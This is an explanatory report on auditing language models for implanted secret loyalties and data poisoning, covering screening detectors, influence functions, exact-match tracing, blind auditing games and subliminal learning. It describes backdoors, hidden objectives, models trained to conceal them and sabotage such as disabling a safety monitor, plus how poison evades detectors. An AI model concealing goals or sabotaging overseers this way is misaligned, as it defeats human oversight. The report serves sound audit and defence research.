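Lamerton and Roger tested a language model on data that did contain a loyalty. They drew 100 random conversations from each diluted training set and had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, rate each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. In the set with 12.5% poison, seven conversations got the top rating, and five of those were poisoned. Three of the five top-rated conversations were poisoned in the 6.25% set, and one of three in the 3.125% set. Lamerton and Roger argue that the method works even at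 the lowest share, because a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation.

That is fair for the shares they tested, but it would not hold in the example corpus. Every sample had two false alarms, and a smaller share of the flagged conversations was poisoned only because there was less poison to find. The three samples should have contained about 22 poisoned conversations in total. The top rating therefore caught roughly 40% of the poison and wrongly flagged about 2% of the rest, though the samples are too small for precise estimates. At those rates, a search of the example corpus would flag about 100 poisoned documents and more than 5 million clean ones. The tested poison was also unusually blatant, since it encouraged users towards political violence and other extreme acts.

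Telling the screening model what to look for can make it much more precise. In *Phantom Transfer*, a model given no information about the attack first picked out suspicious themes from 1,000 examples, then flagged every example that matched them. It caught all of the crude backdoor's examples but also flagged 6.0% of the harmless examples in the same dataset and 7.8% of a clean dataset. When the researchers described the attack in full, the model caught every poisoned example in two other datasets, with false-positive rates of 0.07% and zero.

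The table applies the measured rates to the example corpus, generously assuming they would hold there. The last column shows how many flagged documents an auditor would have to read, in random order, for a 95% chance of reaching a poisoned one.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | False alarms | Documents to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random reading) | – | – | – | 3.1 million |
| Word frequencies, *Phantom Transfer* | 100% | 3.6% | 9.4 million | 110,000 |
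| Ranking on several features, *TraceGuard* | 98.4% | 5.4% | 14 million | 170,000 |
| Language model without a description, *Phantom Transfer* | 100% | 7.8% | 20 million | 240,000 |
| Language model with a full description, *Phantom Transfer* | 100% | 0.07% | 180,000 | 2,200 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's top rating, Lamerton and Roger | About 40% | About 2% | Over 5 million | 160,000 |

Reading 170,000 documents would take one person nearly five years, so people's time would cost far more than the computing. A second language model could check the flagged documents first. Checking 14 million would cost about $1,400 at the Gemini price, and if the second model wrongly flagged 2% of them, 280,000 would remain. The true number would probably be higher, because both detectors would tend to flag the same strange but harmless pages, and this calculation assumes that their mistakes are independent.

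A detector that raises no false alarms in a small test can also raise many in a large corpus. In another of the *Phantom Transfer* tests, a language model with a full description of the attack flagged none of the 1,035 harmless examples. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.29% would do that about one time in twenty, and at that rate it would raise about 750,000 false alarms in the example corpus. To show that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one clean document in a million, someone would have to run it on about 3 million clean documents without a false alarm.

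### Knowing the principal

Knowing whom the loyalty serves greatly narrows the search if the poisoned documents name that person or organisation. Suppose the name appears in one document in a thousand. Searching a phrase index for it then returns about 260,000 documents, including all 250 poisoned ones. Reading 3,100 of these at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned document. Sampling from the whole corpus would require reading about a thousand times as many for the same chance.

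A head of state might appear in 1% of documents, which raises the number a reviewer would need to read to 31,000. For an obscure executive with only 1,000 ordinary mentions, a fifth of the search results would be poisoned, and reading 15 of them would be enough.

An auditor without a specific suspect could work through a list of the 25 or so highest-priority principals. Even if each appeared in one document in a thousand, a language model would have to read at most 6.5 million documents, which would cost about $650.

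The auditor still has to recognise the poisoned documents among the search results. A web crawl contains many sincere articles praising any president, and a poisoned document may read just like them. Comparing the suspected principal with similar figures can help. The auditor might choose four other politicians of similar rank and fame, retrieve the documents about all five, hide the names, and have a language model score how favourable each document is. If one politician gets unusually frequent or uniform praise, the auditor knows which documents to read closely. For five politicians with 260,000 documents each, the scoring would cost about $130.

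This comparison also works better for obscure principals. Suppose favourability scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the poisoned documents score 2 points above the average. Adding 250 of them to 1,000 ordinary documents raises the average by 0.4, which is about 14 times the standard error (the amount by which chance alone would typically move the average). Adding them to 100,000 ordinary documents raises it by only 0.005, or 1.6 standard errors. Differences in how people write about two politicians would easily hide an effect that small.

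Lamerton and Roger made this kind of comparison on the model instead of the data. When the auditor knew both the principal and the conditions that activated the loyalty, the auditor's questions drew out loyal behaviour in 18% of attempts for the true principal and 4% to 8% for four other politicians. An automated auditor that knew only the principal's name found no clear difference. The comparison group mattered because one small model with no loyalty training still gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations with an auditor that knew everything.

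Searching for the principal's name won't find poisoned documents that leave it out. The text might instead use a job title or nickname, which an auditor can add to the search. But some poison looks entirely harmless, and the *Phantom Transfer* detectors flagged at most about 6% of such examples, no better than chance, even when given the principal's identity.

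## Can auditors trace a suspicious behaviour back to its training data?

Poisoned text that looks harmless still has to change the model's weights, so an auditor can look for that effect instead of suspicious wording. If a ministry's assistant keeps recommending one contractor, Acme, the auditor could in principle retrain the model without each document in turn and check whether it still recommends Acme. For the example corpus, that would take 260 million training runs. Data attribution methods try to estimate each document's effect from the finished model, without retraining.

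### How an influence function works

The classic estimate is the influence function, which comes from statistics. For a document z and a behaviour f, it is

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

θ is the list of the model's weights. f(θ) is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability that the model names Acme. Its gradient, ∇f(θ), lists how fast f rises as each weight increases. L(z, θ) is the loss on document z, meaning how badly the model predicts its text. Training reduces the loss, so the document pushes the weights in the direction −∇L(z, θ). The ᵀ means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

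The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the weights change. If many other documents depend on a weight, the loss curves sharply as that weight changes, and one more document can barely shift the weight. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for this.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and ∇f = (2, 1). Much of the training data depends on the first weight, so its entry in H is 10. The second weight's entry is 1, and the other entries are zero. Document A pushes the first weight up by 3, and document B pushes the second up by 2.

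| Document | Influence if we ignore H | Influence with H |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 3 ÷ 10 = 0.6 |
| B | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 2 ÷ 1 = 2 |

Document B does more than document A to make the model recommend Acme, but an auditor who ignored H would read A first. Adding a copy of a document changes f by roughly the document's influence divided by the number of training examples. In a corpus of 1,000 documents, one more copy of B adds about 0.002 to the log-probability of Acme. By the same formula, 250 copies would add 0.5 and make the recommendation about 1.65 times as likely, though the formula is only reliable for small changes.

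### Why large models need an approximation

H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it has 49 billion billion entries, too many to store, and the matrix can't be inverted directly. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats the model's layers as independent, which ignores any interaction between them, and describes each layer with two much smaller matrices.

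The formula also assumes that training ended at a single best set of weights. In practice, developers stop earlier, and many sets of weights fit the data equally well, so H may have no inverse. Grosse and colleagues used a simplified H and added a constant to its diagonal, which guarantees an inverse. The result estimates how a small nudge would change the finished model if it stayed close to its present state. Retraining could have quite different effects. Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss larger reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits, and a general loyalty might well involve such a reorganisation.

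Grosse and colleagues used this method to trace particular outputs from models of up to 52 billion parameters. In one output, an assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, which a keyword search would probably have missed.

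They scanned at least 10 million passages, only a fraction of the pretraining data, and did not cover post-training. Influence was also spread widely. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the output.

Later methods cover more data. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) describes scoring an entire pretraining corpus of 160 billion tokens, in 365 million pieces, for a model with 8 billion parameters. That corpus is more than half the size of the example corpus. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) worked with models of up to 70 billion parameters, but with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples instead of a pretraining corpus. Their software stores a compressed gradient for every example, so it makes the compute-intensive pass through the data only once. Using 1.4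 terabytes of stored gradients, it then ranked the examples for 1,000 different outputs in 14 minutes.

Accuracy has improved less than speed. *LoRIF* reports a correlation of only about 0.40 between the predicted and actual effects of retraining a small model without individual examples. For the 70-billion-parameter model, an AI judge gave the top-ranked examples an average relevance score of 2.9 out of 5.

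### Recovering planted examples

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of its tests. It attributes this to errors in approximating the Hessian (H), uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the possibility that a change in the weights doesn't produce a matching change in behaviour.

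In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), the same group, Li, Zhao and colleagues, then tested the methods on a backdoor. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned. Given a prompt that triggered the backdoor, the standard influence function put three to five poisoned examples in its top 100, no better than chance. With the group's own method, almost all of the top 100 were poisoned. This method compares examples using the model's internal state just before it answers and the change in that state that would make the answer more likely.

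The result is impressive, but the test prompts and the poisoned examples all contained the same trigger, which probably made the model's internal states easy to match. The dataset also had only 4,750 clean examples. In the example corpus, if one clean document in 10,000 scored as highly as the poison, 26,000 clean documents would rank alongside it.

A narrow loyalty acts only under certain conditions, and *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a behaviour closer to that. The team trained Qwen3-8B to give a wrong answer only when a trigger appeared in the right context, and added harmless examples with the trigger in other contexts. Their most successful method, TracIn, compares gradients at several snapshots saved during training. Of the 5% of examples it ranked highest, 57% were poisoned when f measured the model's whole response, and 95% were when f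 measured only the answer. None of the three other gradient methods got above 32%, however the team defined f. Removing the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked highest and retraining cut the backdoor's success rate from 81% to about 5%.

An auditor investigating favouritism has to choose carefully what to measure, because the only word in a long procurement memo that reveals the favour might be the name of the recommended contractor.

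Attribution also becomes less accurate when many documents teach the same thing, and an attacker typically plants hundreds of them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts and varied how many documents stated each one. With one document per fact, EK-FAC ranked the right document first about 70% of the time. With 50, it placed only 45% of the right documents in its top 50. Another method, TRAK, fell from about 90% to below 10%. EK-FAC's result is still good for an auditor, because about 22 of the first 50 documents would be relevant.

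Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to averaging. Only a few words in each document state the fact, but the usual score averages over every word. The usual loss also gives little weight to words the model has already learned well, because the gradient for a word predicted with probability p shrinks in proportion to 1 − p. They removed that factor and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, a simple gradient method went from finding 1% of the right documents to finding all of them. Keyword search also did well throughout, since the invented facts used distinctive names.

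### Causes that don't resemble the behaviour

A loyal model may act in ways its training examples never showed. Similarly, models fine-tuned to write insecure code have also begun giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tested whether gradients could connect those answers to the code. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 matching secure examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of the harmful answers. When one insecure and one secure example were picked at random, the insecure one scored higher 87% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60% for a Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing. Both results show a connection, but at 60% an auditor would have to read many secure examples to find the insecure ones.

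*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examines a more realistic case, because nobody had planted the behaviour. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, noticed that OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, became more willing after preference training to meet harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. They subtracted the model's internal activity on its old answers from its activity on the new ones, then looked for preference pairs whose preferred and rejected answers showed a similar difference in activity.

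Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs out of 378,000 and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%. The search cost about $30, against $320 for a gradient method and $500 for an AI judge. Many of the top pairs had a harmful answer marked as the better one. The data came from 20 AI models, and removing data from the four worst contributors cut the behaviour by 84%, so tracing can also help auditors find sources they should investigate.

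*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports their story, since the many available methods rank training examples differently. A developer under suspicion might run several and submit only the results that trace the behaviour to ordinary news articles. Auditors should run the analysis themselves and choose the method before they see any results.

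### Exact-match tracing

A much simpler approach is to search the training data for the model's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this across trillions of tokens. It uses a phrase index like Infini-gram's to find the longest passages in an answer that also appear word for word in the corpus, then ranks the documents containing them by word overlap.

Causal attribution estimates whether a document made an answer more likely, while an exact match shows only that the document contains the same words. Thousands of documents may share a sentence, and the model might have written it without any one of them. *STRIDE* (2026) used 256 subsets of the pretraining data to test how well different methods predicted the effect of changing the data. For a model with 1.38 billion parameters, predictions based on word overlap correlated only about 0.09 with the actual effects.

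Exact matching can also miss the most important part of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by a 32-billion-parameter model. About 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's reasoning and about 1% in its decision. Exact matching is also vulnerable to small changes in wording. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming variables in code broke up the long matches, and the tool often failed to rank the true source first.

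Exact matching would probably work well on a backdoor with a fixed output, such as the declaration of love that Lamerton and Roger taught their model. It works poorly on a slant that the model words differently each time.

### Reading the training data out of the model

An auditor can also start from the model's internal activity and infer what kind of data shaped it. The auditor runs the same text through the model before and after fine-tuning and subtracts one set of internal activity from the other. Software can translate the difference into the words it makes more likely. The auditor can also add an exaggerated version of the difference to the model, which is called steering, and see what the model writes. None of this requires the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a narrow subject leaves readable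 traces in these differences.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared test models that researchers gave a behaviour after ordinary post-training with ones where they built it into post-training. How readable the behaviour's traces were depended strongly on the training method, and also on how the researchers generated the training data and which earlier model they used for comparison. A developer hiding a loyalty can choose all of these, and would supply the earlier model itself. If the loyalty entered during pretraining, there may be no clean earlier model to compare.

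### Describing what a dataset teaches

Researchers can also use interpretability tools to describe a dataset before anyone trains on it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analyses preference data with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break complicated data into features a person can often name. With these features, researchers can describe what the labels encode without specifying in advance what to look for.

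*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), also from Goodfire, proposes a way to identify what a model will learn from its post-training data and to block the unwanted parts. Goodfire says in a summary that, working with 260,000 preference pairs, it predicted which behaviours preference training would strengthen or weaken and traced each one to the data responsible. The predictions had an R² of 0.9, meaning they accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the model actually learned.

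This method is attractive for an audit because auditors do not have to observe the behaviour first. An entry such as "praises one party's economic policy" in a list of predicted changes would be an obvious lead. But a high R² mostly reflects large, common changes, such as longer answers or more refusals. A few hundred pairs about one politician could have almost no effect on R² if they changed the model's behaviour only under rare conditions. The method also needs a lot of access. Ai2 (the Allen Institute) lists the preference data, intermediate versions of the model, training recipes and evaluations among the materials that made this research possible.

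### Can auditors supply the missing behaviour?

Attribution has to start from a behaviour, so an auditor has nothing to trace while a loyalty is dormant. In both backdoor experiments above, the researchers knew the trigger and used prompts that contained it. Goodfire tried to reduce this dependence on knowing what to look for by comparing random user prompts with random training pairs and looking for clusters. The clusters revealed the growing willingness to help with harmful requests, but Goodfire does not claim they would have been enough to identify the specific behaviour it had studied. If a loyalty stays dormant on every sampled prompt, the model's answers before and after training might not differ in any relevant way.

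An auditor could instead make up examples of the behaviour. For each of the 25 or so highest-priority principals, the auditor would write situations in which a loyal model might act on its loyalty, write a loyal answer to each, and look for the training examples that make those answers more likely. Computing time would not be the obstacle, at least for post-training data. With 40 situations per principal, the auditor would have 1,000 answers, which the *LoRIF* software could process in about 14 minutes for a dataset like the one in its largest test. Covering 2,000 principals would take about 19 hours.

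There is some evidence that invented answers can work. Reddy and colleagues used unsafe answers from an existing collection to search 939,343 post-training examples, which took about an hour on eight GPUs. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched the unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were harder to trick into harmful behaviour, and the success rate of one kind of attack fell by up to 22%. But removing a fifth of a dataset requires far less precision than finding a few hundred documents. The study also found that the gradients of one model's answers do not always carry over to another's, so answers written by an auditor may be a poor substitute for what a loyal model would write.

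Auditors also need to choose the right situations, as Lamerton and Roger's auditors did when they questioned the loyal models. Attribution might work in a wider range of situations, since the model does not have to produce the loyal answer, but none of these experiments tested that on a hidden loyalty.

Sincere praise of a president would cause false leads here, as it does in a search by name. The auditor could again compare similar politicians, this time looking for a group of examples that strongly affects the model's behaviour towards only one of them. If there is no such group, the auditor may have tested the wrong principal or the wrong situations, or the model may have no implanted allegiance. The auditor can't tell which from the ranking alone.

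## Do auditors with training data find more in blind tests?

In a blind test, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. If only some of the auditors receive the training data, comparing their results with the others' suggests how much the data helps. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025) describes the best-known test of this kind, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran at Anthropic.

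The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the hidden objective of pleasing reward models. They invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as scoring a recipe higher if it contains chocolate. Haiku's training data included about half a million documents about a fictional Oxford study that had found these mistakes. Further training rewarded Haiku for exploiting most of the mistakes and penalised it for admitting that it did so. Haiku then put chocolate in unsuitable recipes and, for no apparent reason, urged users to vote. It also exploited five mistakes that the further training had left out, which suggests it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

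This objective served no person or company, so it was not an allegiance. But the auditors faced a similar problem, because they had to find one hidden cause behind many small oddities.

### Four teams and their access

Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data. The sample held 4.5 million passages of pretraining text, about 70,000 example conversations and about 10,000 answers from reinforcement learning. About 450 of the pretraining passages, one in 10,000, came from the planted documents. A fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only chat with the model. To win, a team had to explain why the model ended its poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list more than 90% of the 52 mistakes.

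| Team | Access | Route to the planted documents | Working hours | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | Internal features of the model | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Odd behaviours, then internal features | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Data and chat (weights available but unused) | Hints from the model, then keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Chat only | Never found the objective | Over 14 | Over 70 |

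A single researcher on Team 1 solved the game. He gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and used a sparse autoencoder to see which of the model's features became active. One of those features was also active on the planted documents, and he learned the objective by reading them. This took 90 minutes, but the figure is flattering because Team 1 became a separate team only after he had finished. Marks and colleagues split it from Team 2 because he was in New York and had solved the game before most of his Californian colleagues were awake.

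Team 2 listed the model's strange behaviours and worked through related features until it reached the same documents. The organisers had accidentally left tags from the training process in 44 of the example conversations, which helped the team somewhat. Marks and colleagues doubt that this decided the outcome.

Team 3 started the model's replies with half a sentence about what the model should not mention and let the model finish. Some replies mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. Before searching the data for those words, the team searched for two invented names from a training answer. One of them, Carlos Mendoza, appeared in a planted document because the AI model that wrote the documents tended to reuse names.

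Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. Marks and colleagues are confident that it could have won, since the model would describe the Oxford study in detail to anyone who asked about it by name. But the team had too many possible explanations to check. For example, it could not rule out that someone had simply trained the model to show each behaviour. Looking at the training data could have ruled this out.

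### How much the data explains

Teams 3 and 4 are the closest comparison, since neither looked inside the model. The team with data found the objective in 10 researcher-hours, and the team without it failed after more than 70. But the teams were made up of different people, and four teams is a very small sample. If data made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team without data. Having both data and weights did not guarantee success. Fabien Roger, a co-author of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tried a prototype of the game with the same access as Teams 1 and 2 and had not found the objective after nine hours.

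No team had the data without the model. Marks and colleagues later searched the data to see whether it alone would have been enough to find the answer, which they already knew. Half of the results for "AI model" were planted, as were one in seven for "reward hack". Searching for the odd habits worked less well. Fewer than one in 400 results for "movie" and "recommend" together were planted.

Embedding search did better. Searching for the sentence that Team 1 had given the model returned a planted document in 20th place, without using the audited model. Searching for a description of one habit, writing whole numbers with decimal places, returned a planted document in first place. Searches for conversations that showed the habits usually found nothing unless the conversations mentioned AI. Marks and colleagues also sorted the corpus into 1,000 clusters and had a language model label them, and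 one label described biases in reward models. They don't think clustering alone would have solved the game, but a person could read 1,000 labels in a few hours.

So auditors could probably have solved this game with the data alone, but mainly because the planted documents stated the objective outright. These documents were also about a hundred times more common than 250 poisoned documents would be in the example corpus, and they were next to each other, so an auditor who found one would find several. Marks and colleagues expect keyword search to be of little use on real pretraining data.

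The example conversations are a better guide to what an auditor might see if a careful developer had implanted a loyalty. In more than half of them, the answer exploited at least one of the 52 mistakes, so the teams had plenty of evidence of the behaviour. Yet all three winners learned its cause from the planted documents. Similarly, an auditor might read dozens of conversations that recommend Acme without realising that they share a purpose.

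Some of the rules made the search harder than it would be in practice. The teams could not compare the data with any outside corpus or run another language model over large numbers of documents, though a real auditor could do both.

Team 3's approach also depended on the model revealing something to search for. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents, then trained it more thoroughly not to confess. Two techniques that had extracted information from the original model in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts almost never worked on the new one, and writing the start of the model's replies no longer helped. The researchers found an internal feature that was active both when the model exploited a mistake and when it read the planted documents. But nobody ran a new auditing game, so it is unknown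 whether auditors would have noticed that feature or could have searched the data successfully without a hint from the model.

### Questioning a loyal model and reading its data

Lamerton and Roger did not run a blind game, but they questioned models with an actual loyalty, to one politician, and also examined the training data. Their questioning used five techniques:

- asking the model directly
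- starting its reply
- starting a private note in which it plans its reply
- having it continue plain text outside the chat format
- having it write the user's messages as well as its own

Each combination of technique, model and level of advance knowledge produced 30 answers. At the three lowest levels, the auditor knew at most that the model might have a secret loyalty and what conditions would activate it. None of the 3,150 answers from seven loyal models revealed the loyalty.

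The results improved a little once the auditor knew the politician's name, with direct questions exposing the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts on the three main models. On the three models whose training data contained only 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% poisoned conversations, no technique succeeded more than once in 30 attempts. Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, ran 100 audits on each of these three models. It brought out loyal behaviour in three of the 300 audits, and in all three it had been given the politician's name and the activating conditions beforehand.

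Reading the training data of the same three models found far more than the 300 automated conversations, which had found almost nothing. In the screening described earlier, which cost a few cents, Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 transcripts from each training set. Among its top-rated transcripts from the three sets, 5 of 7, 3 of 5 and 1 of 3 were poisoned.

But the samples are tiny. A 95% confidence interval for 1 in 3 runs from about 1% to 91%. The share of flagged transcripts that are poisoned also depends on how common the poison is:

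share of flags that are poisoned = rs / (rs + f(1 − s))

Here s is the poisoned share of the data, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. The table uses r = 40% and f = 2%, the rough estimates from the search calculations above.

| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned transcripts expected among 100 | Share of top ratings that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12.5 | 74% |
| 6.25% | 6.25 | 57% |
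| 3.125% | 3.1 | 39% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 2% |
| 250 in 260 million | 0.0001 | 0.002% |

The first three rows are close to what Lamerton and Roger observed. The last row is for a share of poisoned documents about 32,500 times lower than the lowest they tested. At that share, about one in 10,000 samples of 100 documents would contain a poisoned document, while Haiku would still give its top rating to about two harmless documents in each sample.

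Even at 3.125%, more than a quarter of repeat tests would not give any poisoned transcript the top rating. Lamerton and Roger had no entirely clean training set for comparison. With two false alarms per sample on average, a clean set would produce three or more top ratings about one time in three. An auditor therefore could not have identified the 3.125% set from the number of top ratings alone and would have had to read the transcripts that received them. That would probably have worked here because the poisoned ones were blatant.

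### Audits that did without the data

Larger tests show how far auditors can get by examining only the model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B by implanting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours include flattery, opposition to AI regulation and one labelled secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per audit, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

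The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which has another AI model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. Tools for looking inside the model did less well. Both figures are generous because the investigator had ten guesses and every model had something to find, so it could never wrongly flag a clean one.

The investigator's success rate depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. Half of the models had trained on documents describing the behaviour, and the other half on conversations demonstrating it. Some models in each half had also received stronger training against confessing. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group, which had trained on documents and had the weaker training against confessing, and in 22.2% of audits of the hardest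 group, which had trained on conversations and had the stronger training. The best tool exceeded 80% on both groups of document-trained models, but no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points in the hardest group.

A likely reason is that a model trained on documents has learned sentences that describe its behavior. It can reproduce them when it continues plain text, because that task is close to its original training. A model trained on conversations has learned how to act but may never have been trained on a description of its behavior.

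Demonstrations should also be harder to find by searching the data, because they contain the behavior without naming it. When Marks and colleagues searched with descriptions of Haiku's habits, they often found planted documents because those documents described the habits too. The 2025 game was therefore probably easy both for auditors who questioned the model and for those who searched its data. A developer implanting a loyalty would not need to write documents that describe it.

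Sheshadri and colleagues also found that extra evidence can make an audit worse. When the investigator received summaries of Petri's conversations with the model, its success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. It spent its time testing ideas from the summaries and missed behaviours it would otherwise have found. Training data could have the same effect, since a large corpus contains many strange documents unrelated to the behaviour.

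Auditors may not need the training data if a model does not hide its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting files or disabling a safety monitor, but did not train them to avoid detection. Two harmless versions served as controls. The auditor, Samuel Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, correctly identified all five models within two hours.

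Bowman worked from about 2,100 automated test conversations, which included the models' private reasoning and replies that the software had started for them. Bowman put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. Treutlein and colleagues mention no search of the training data.

The automated auditor's summaries and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its ratings of individual conversations were nearly always right, but combining thousands of ratings hid the evidence. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Auditors who receive only a summary of a training corpus would have the same difficulty, because a few hundred documents hardly change an average.

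### The same auditor with and without data

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) came closest to isolating the value of training data. Some AI companies let customers fine-tune their models, which a customer can abuse to remove a model's safety limits. Egler and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 audit eight malicious fine-tuning jobs and five harmless ones, 20 times each. Each audit gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. They varied the auditor's tools and measured how many audits of malicious jobs scored above a threshold that few audits of harmless jobs reached.

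| Auditor's tools | Caught with 1% false alarms | Caught with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Reading the training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Both | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Both, plus a set of harmful requests the auditor can adapt | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the data | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these, plus running code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

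Reading the data was far more useful than questioning the models. Doing both was no better than just reading the data, but the auditor did much better once it could use what it had read to adapt a standard set of harmful requests. In one job, the training data taught the model a cipher. The auditor worked out the cipher from three examples and used it to ask both versions of the model how to make a bomb. The original model gave a confused reply, and the fine-tuned one answered the question. In the 2025 game, Team 3 had instead used hints from the model to decide what to look for in the data.

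The 1% column is fragile because each row uses only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so 1% means a single false alarm. With 1% false alarms, letting the auditor run code seems to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2%, but with 5% the gain is less than one percentage point. The advantage of training data over questioning is much more reliable because it is large in both columns.

This result may still not carry over to a search for an implanted loyalty. These attacks made a model answer harmful requests, which an auditor can test with a standard list of questions. No such list exists for loyalty to an unknown principal. The company also ran the fine-tuning itself, so it knew it had all the data, and it could assume the original model was harmless. Even so, when the auditor could only read the data, it had trouble with the fine-tuning jobs that used ciphers, one in which only 1% of the examples were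 bad, and one whose examples looked entirely harmless.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would randomly assign auditors of similar skill to three groups, with access to the model, the data or both, and give them equal time. It would also need many more audits than the 2025 game. Suppose data raised the success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%, as the best tool did in *AuditBench*. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, researchers would need about 75 audits in each group. Each audit in a group should be of a different model, because repeated audits of one model mostly show how hard that model is to audit. Human teams would need thousands of hours for this, so most of the auditors would have to be AI systems.

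The test would also need clean models with ordinary, opinionated training data, including sincere praise of politicians. To show that auditors wrongly accuse fewer than 1% of innocent developers, researchers would need about 300 audits of clean models with no false accusations. Auditors should have to name one principal and lose points for naming the wrong one.

The people planting the loyalties should work as a careful developer would, with no document stating the loyalty and examples as rare as they would be in a real corpus. They should know which detectors the auditors have, and the auditors should be free to run language models over all the data.

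Some of the games should also leave out part of the data. Marks and colleagues did this, but not as part of the contest. They gave the teams reinforcement learning data without the conversations that had trained Haiku to keep its secret, and told them only that it was the highest-scoring quarter. A team that noticed the gap would have learned that the model had been trained to conceal something.

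Researchers could run a simpler version now, because Sheshadri and colleagues released the training data for their 56 models. They could mix each model's data into a large ordinary corpus, add clean models, and run the same investigator with and without access to the corpus.

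## What if no single document looks suspicious?

Egler and colleagues' auditing agent had trouble with a fine-tuning job whose examples all looked harmless. Other auditors would probably struggle too, because models can learn things that no single example in a dataset states. A model can pick up a trait from text unrelated to it. It can also draw a conclusion by combining facts that are harmless on their own.

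### A fondness for wolves, learned from numbers

In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues described the transfer of traits between models through unrelated text and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They told one copy of the model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without ever showing it the instruction about the animal.

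Before training, the student model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers when asked for its favourite animal. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so in up to 50.4% when the team trained and tested it with Qwen's standard system prompt, the background instruction that precedes a conversation. With a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT, the share reached 97.9%. The effect did not appear for every animal (there was none for dolphins) or in every model.

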